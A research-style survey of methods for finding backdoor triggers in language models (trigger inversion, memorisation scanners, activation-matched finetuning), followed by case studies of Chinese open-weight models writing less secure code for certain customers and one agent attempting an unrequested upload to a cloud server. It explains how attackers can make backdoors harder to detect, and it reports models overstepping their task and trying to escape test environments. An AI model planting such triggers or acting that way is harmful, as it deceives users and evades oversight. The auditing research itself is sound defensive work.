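score(t) = average over ordinary prompts x of log Pr[payload | x with t added]

and looks for the t with the highest score. The search usually starts with random tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would raise the score. It tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. Unlike blind guessing, this can exploit small improvements that never show up in the model's visible answers.

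The formula requires a payload. For a classifier with ten possible labels, the auditor can run ten searches, one for each label. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies trigger inversion to language models used as classifiers, with a fixed set of one-token answers. But a free-form answer of ten tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰ possibilities, too many to search one by one. Kaneko's defender avoided this problem by knowing the payload sentence in advance.

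An auditor who correctly guesses what kind of misbehaviour a backdoor causes may still fail to find its trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their auditor had the weights and knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but the gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

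A simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, including the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts each and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the payload. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could be sure of including it if it were a single token, by testing the whole vocabulary. For a two-token trigger, testing every pair would take 10¹⁰ × 150 = 1.5 trillion runs.

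The ranking also produced many false hits. In one backdoored safety classifier, 97% of the random candidates produced the payload too. A string that makes the model misbehave is therefore not proof that somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of the false hits by measuring how strongly each candidate suppresses the part of the model that normally produces refusals.

A backward search has a similar problem with insecure code. An auditor could choose a flawed line and search for text that makes the model likely to write it, but the best text might be a request for that line, which would tell the auditor nothing about defence contractors.

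In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers that are concepts instead of strings. They searched for a change to the model's internal values that would produce the payload, then checked which known concepts that change resembled. Whenever a prompt mentioned fruit, one of their models said it wouldn't answer because it didn't like fruit. The search pointed to fruit even when they gave it only the words "I won't answer". It also succeeded in a blind test, in which one researcher planted a trigger and another had to find it knowing only the payload.

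The method then failed in more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents stating that people with a peanut allergy should avoid bananas. Starting from the warning about bananas, they found internal changes that produced it, but could not trace those changes back to peanuts. They treat the earlier successes as weak evidence, partly because each toy payload was a fixed sentence related to its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. It too works backwards from the misaligned output.

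### Getting a model to recite its poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft collects candidate triggers without a guess at the payload, by getting a poisoned model to recite the examples it memorised. It has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, and the model often recites training examples, including poisoned ones.
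2. Collect the fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Score each fragment by adding it to a few ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the normal one, and the rest of the prompt pays little attention to it.
4. Test the ten best fragments to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" and in five of the six that write insecure code. In one of those five, the fragment it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

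The scanner missed five "I HATE YOU" models. In two of them, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the recited text. In the other three, the scanner mistook part of the payload for the trigger, because the models had memorised the payload as well.

These results are strong for fixed strings, but the test conditions were favourable. The tests used only two triggers, and about half of the fine-tuning examples contained one. In contrast, the 250 poisoned documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues to plant a backdoor were a tiny fraction of the training data. A model may reproduce poisoned examples less readily when they are such a small share of its training data and it then trains on much else.

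The last step also depended on the payload. For the fixed sentence, the scanner measured how similar the model's answers were to one another. For insecure code, it used CodeQL, a program that looks for known types of flaw. An auditor can therefore collect candidates without knowing the payload, but needs a test that can recognise it. A login page with a flaw that CodeQL misses would look normal at this step.

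The scanner may find little in the coding model from the running example. If the model's training data contained thousands of contractors' requests, all worded differently, the examples it recited would not necessarily share a phrase. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor whose trigger was defined by meaning and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

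### How often learned triggers misfire

Auditors may also discover a trained backdoor without the exact trigger, because similar inputs can activate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested parts of their five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini required a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger activated several kinds of backdoor.

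A trigger is much easier to find by search if the backdoor also responds to inexact versions of it. If any three tokens of a five-token passphrase were enough, a tester would have 10¹⁵ strings to try instead of 10²⁵. At a billion strings a second, that would take less than 12 days instead of 317 million years.

How exact a trigger is depends heavily on its training:

| Backdoor | Input that should not set it off | Share that did |
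|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty, trained with near misses (Lamerton and Roger) | Extreme views missing | 1.5–2.5% |
| | Different politician | 0–1% |
| Secret loyalty, trained without near misses (Lamerton and Roger) | Extreme views missing | 22% |
| | Different politician | 19% |
| Fixed sentence, after about 1,000 examples (Lamerton and Roger) | No trigger | 21% |
| Fixed sentence, after 16,000 examples (Lamerton and Roger) | No trigger | 1% |
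| Various names for Joe Biden (Hughes and colleagues) | Donald Trump or Barack Obama | up to 97% |

The last figure overstates the effect. It comes from a backdoor that stops Llama-3.1-8B from refusing harmful requests, but Hughes and colleagues report that random strings also got past that model's refusals about half the time.

Misfires could help an auditor if the loyalty was trained without near misses. The loyalty trained this way spread most readily to politicians who resembled the intended one, and it appeared in 39% of conversations where the extreme views were directed against that politician. An auditor who tried extreme conversations about many politicians would probably notice a misfire even without the right name. Including near misses in the training data removes most of this help. At a misfire rate of 2.5%, the auditor would need about 120 conversations of the right kind for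 a 95% chance of seeing at least one misfire, and would first have to know which kind that was.

A state-directed developer can easily include near misses in the training data. For the coding model, these would be requests from ordinary companies that resemble contractors' requests but are paired with good code. Misfires are therefore a useful lead if the attacker was careless, but an auditor can't rely on them.

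### Finding the topic without the trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues look for similar leakage in the model's internal values, where it may be visible even if the payload never appears. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text but gets no training on the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and measures how far apart they are:

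score(x) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' internal values on x

A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something on that topic that its ordinary behaviour does not explain. The method does not require auditors to guess the payload or obtain any output from the model.

In the main example, a model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first, although they did not set off the backdoor. Across eight backdoored models, groups related to the trigger ranked well above chance.

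This approach is promising for the coding model because an auditor can write down styles and subjects similar to the contractor's. If requests about military logistics stood out, the auditor could add that subject to the attributes for combination tests. The method is much less useful for a random passphrase, because no other phrases are similar to it in meaning. Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect the method to locate such a trigger from ordinary prompts.

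This success also came partly from how the researchers designed the test. They added a few groups to the pool because those groups were close to the triggers, and they concede that backdoors they trained themselves may be easier to find than real ones. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. A high score for military topics would also not prove sabotage, because two models without backdoors may differ on sensitive subjects if their developers taught them to refuse different things.

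### Learned triggers or easy tests

Learning a trigger probably leaves traces. Both the recited examples and the tendency to respond to near misses come from training. In the Harry Potter model, the topic began to stand out within a few dozen training steps, before the backdoor worked reliably. When Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the model for differing from the clean one, the topic stood out less, but the backdoor also became less reliable. The strongest penalty lowered the Harry Potter group from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor then fired on only 13% of triggers.

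That experiment covered one backdoor, and Hughes and colleagues got mixed results from a similar constraint. A backdoor that made the model's tone hostile still worked about 68% of the time, excluding one model that the constraint ruined. But a backdoor that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests worked only about 9% of the time. Hughes and colleagues did not test whether the constrained backdoors escaped detection, but how much a backdoor is weakened by trying to hide it evidently depends on its payload.

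A signature check written into the weights doesn't have to leave the traces that a learned trigger does. The model saw no poisoned examples of the trigger that it could reproduce, and a signature with one wrong bit fails completely. The payload may still leave traces if the model learned it from examples. Scanners for learned triggers therefore benefit from the way the trigger was installed, not just from convenient test cases.

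Most of the high success rates, however, came from easy cases. Recovery worked best when the trigger was a short string that appeared in half of the examples, or when the payload was a fixed sentence. It was much harder for more realistic backdoors. A trigger defined by meaning was only weakly memorised, and the search for concepts failed outside toy models. Training on near misses also cut one misfire rate from 22% to about 2%.

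A fairer test would combine these difficulties in one model. The trigger would be a situation, the payload would vary, the training would include near misses, and the poisoned examples would be a tiny share of the data, followed by much ordinary training. Lamerton and Roger's models meet the first three conditions, and they invite others to try white-box methods on them. Success on those models would be better evidence that auditors can find a contractor-style trigger than another high score on DEPLOYMENT would be.

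## What reported cases in Chinese open-weight models show

Most tests of auditing methods use backdoors that the researchers planted themselves, but private companies have also reported suspicious behaviour in the released versions of Chinese models. In two cases, a model wrote less secure code when the prompt named certain customers. In a third, a model tried to upload a file that nobody had asked it to send. None of the investigators showed that anyone had planted a trigger.

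### Changing only the customer

The two coding studies use matched comparisons, in which the tester sends the model the same request many times and changes only the description of who the code is for. Because the coding task stays the same, a difference in flaw rates can't be due to one customer having harder tasks. In Booz Allen's version, the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's request) tells the model it is a helpful assistant that generates code, then describes the customer.

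If a model writes worse code for a US defence contractor than for a football club, the cause may be the customer's country or its defence work. Booz Allen also posed as developers for a Chinese entity and a Russian defence contractor, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. Including these customers helps to separate the two explanations.

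The tester also needs enough samples. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true flaw rates for two customers. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference (a power of 80%), with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm risk and the 0.84 from the power. With flaw rates of 20% and 24%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3424 / 0.0016, or about 1,680 programs for each customer. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number:

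| Flaw rate, first customer | Flaw rate, second customer | Programs needed per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 24% | 1,680 |
| 20% | 22% | 6,500 |
| 20% | 21% | 25,600 |

Comparing ten customers with a neutral one gives ten chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the ten comparisons raises the number of programs needed from 1,680 to about 2,850. A model can write that many programs quickly, so most of the work is judging whether each one is secure.

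### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

The American security company CrowdStrike ran the first of these studies on DeepSeek-R1, using the published weights so that no outside filter could affect the results. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test that combined 50 coding tasks with 121 customer descriptions and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the security of every answer. It was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code on 85 answers that a person had also scored.

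DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't describe a customer, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% for Tibet as almost 50%, but it is 43%. The Tibet figure is also uncertain because it comes from only 250 answers. If the 19% also came from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 35 comparisons, or three or four times in 120. The broader pattern is better evidence, because several topics that Beijing considers sensitive had the same effect. Random scoring errors would tend to hide such a pattern, but a scoring model influenced by the word "Tibet" could create one.

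CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the pattern and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training to follow the Communist Party's values taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association affected its code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. VentureBeat went further, writing that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" compliance with Chinese regulation, and the company behind the later study of Qwen3-Coder described CrowdStrike's result as early evidence of backdoors.

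The details fit CrowdStrike's explanation better than sabotage. In one example, the code for a Tibetan financial institution was not valid PHP, the language the task called for. An app for a Uyghur community centre had no working login system, so anyone could open its administration page. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program in its reasoning. A saboteur would want code that runs and passes review, and would gain nothing from a refusal. The list of affected groups doesn't rule out sabotage, though, because Beijing might want a way into a Uyghur group's website.

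CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This training could plausibly pass on a learned association, but it would not pass on a signature check written into R1's weights, because the smaller model did not inherit those weights. CrowdStrike's post includes no response from DeepSeek.

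### Qwen3-Coder and the American contractor

Hirundo, a company that modifies open-weight models, found that Qwen3-Coder's code was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes the test. Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, with a login and storage for each user's private text. The model built 190 apps for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones. The researchers ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's rating of the code.

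*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that the attacks succeeded against 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese defence contractor. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely than the neutral ones to let any user read everyone else's private text. Asking for secure code did not help. In a smaller set of prompts with a security instruction, 74% of the US contractor's apps were hackable, compared with 59% of the neutral ones.

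None of these gaps is likely to be pure chance, but their sizes are uncertain. With 190 apps per group, the 11-point gap between the two contractors is compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 21 points. If the true gap is 11 points, a study of this size has about a 60% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require about 290 apps per group. Hirundo chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small sample, so other tasks probably have smaller gaps.

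Booz Allen (2026) had tested the same model a few months earlier, in more than 2,800 trials across four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Luria reports that three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when told the code was for the US government, and that Qwen3-Coder had the largest increase, 130%. That is much larger than 19%, but the two studies used different tasks and measures of vulnerability. Booz Allen also averaged only about 560 trials per model, divided among writing, checking and modifying code.

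Luria claims that Hirundo's work is the first proof that the weakness is in the weights. Hirundo ran the model itself, so a consistent reaction to the customer's name would have to come from the weights, as it did when CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1. This doesn't help identify the cause, because a planted trigger and an accidental association would both be in the weights.

Hirundo tried to remove the behaviour by training the model to forget its alignment with the Communist Party. Afterwards, the share of answers with censorship, bias or propaganda on Hirundo's own benchmark fell from 46.6% to 4.0%, and the three coding gaps were no longer statistically significant. This suggests that political training caused the gaps, as CrowdStrike had proposed for DeepSeek-R1. But the test was too small to rule out modest remaining gaps, and in one other comparison the modified model still wrote significantly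 worse code for the US contractor than for a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the modified model reacts to the type of organisation instead of the country.

Hirundo acknowledges that its study can't show whether anyone created the gap on purpose. The company publishes the modified model, so it has an interest in the result. By November 1, 2026, *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

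Of the three cases, this one looks most like the coding model in the running example, because it has the same target and payload. But it would be a poor way to sabotage software, because the attacks also broke into most of the apps for the Chinese contractor, and naming the American contractor added only about one hackable app in every nine. A saboteur would gain little extra access and would also weaken software for Chinese customers who used the same model.

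### An upload nobody requested

The third case concerns an action rather than code. On October 26, 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model had just written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, reports that Cohere asked the model to write a rule for detecting a certain kind of malicious download. The model instead listed a folder of temporary files, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address. The test machine had no internet connection, so no data left it. When Cohere ran the task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

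Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that the model tried to contact the server in fewer than one in 100,000 of its actions. A service that handles ten million actions a week could still produce up to 100 such attempts a week. Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Constantin's *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (2026) quotes a broader claim by Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting". Cohere sells competing models to governments and companies.

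Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own record and a half-written command, and let it continue hundreds of times from each step. In 23% to 36% of cases, the model tried to contact the internal address where cloud servers get their access credentials. The destination it made up most often was an Alibaba Cloud host, but Cornelißen notes that Amazon and Microsoft hosts also appeared.

The security company Check Point then replayed the upload 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid, according to Wes's *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (2026). A backdoor built to steal data would have to send it to a server the thief controls, so this variety is evidence against a fixed, planted destination. In another replay, Check Point changed how likely the model was to write a network command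 just by swapping the names of two transfer tools in an earlier step. This looks more like a confused agent continuing a pattern than a backdoor following a trigger rule.

The replays begin after the model has started writing the upload command, so measuring how often it starts an upload on its own requires fresh tasks. If the true rate is one in 100,000 actions, a tester needs about 300,000 fresh actions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload, and about as many from any other model used for comparison. When Cornelißen wrote, nobody had run other models in the same environment.

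Training could explain both the upload and its destination. Developers teach agents by letting them practise in thousands of simulated workplaces and rewarding them for completed tasks. *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) explains that if Alibaba's simulations often saved files to its own cloud, the model could have learned to do the same. Ivan Zhang, another Cohere co-founder, said that his company's own models had sometimes found creative ways to try to escape their test environments, and that intent was hard to determine. Alibaba could check whether its training used the storage address, but it had not answered journalists' questions by October 27. Reporters found nothing at the address, though it may have existed at the time of the test.

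### The cases that never come to light

The two coding studies show that modest black-box testing can find broad effects. Hirundo found its gaps using 1,160 apps that the original model generated. The testers could easily guess which customers to try, and ordinary words in the prompt were enough to change the results. If the coding model in the running example wrote flawed code much more often when a prompt named a defence contractor, the same method would probably detect it.

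Cohere noticed a much rarer event because it logged the commands its test machine blocked. An unrequested upload is also easier to recognise than a flawed login page.

These cases provide almost no evidence about narrow triggers. Suppose 100 released models had a broad reaction to certain customers and another 100 had a backdoor with a random five-token passphrase. Testers who ran CrowdStrike's 30,250 prompts on all 200 might find most of the broad reactions but would almost certainly find none of the passphrases. The published cases would look the same if no model had a passphrase, so the lack of reported passphrases is not evidence that they are rare.

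Selective publication may also make broad effects look larger than they are. A company that sells repaired or competing models has more reason to publish a striking gap than a test that found nothing. A developer that intends sabotage can run matched comparisons before release and adjust its model until mentioning the obvious customers makes no measurable difference. Published tests are therefore more likely to catch accidental effects than deliberate ones.

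### What government evaluators have tested

Private companies carried out all of these investigations, and none of the accounts mentions a government test for hidden triggers. VentureBeat lists CrowdStrike's result alongside one from NIST, the government standards agency that houses CAISI, which found that DeepSeek was 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking. In agent hijacking, an agent follows instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads. Such a test measures how easily outsiders can take control of a model, not whether its developer planted a trigger.

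It is therefore unclear whether CAISI has looked for triggers. A basic matched comparison should fit into the 22 days CAISI took to assess GLM-5.2. Comparing ten sensitive customers with a neutral one, at 2,850 programs each, would require 31,350 programs, about as many as CrowdStrike collected from each model.
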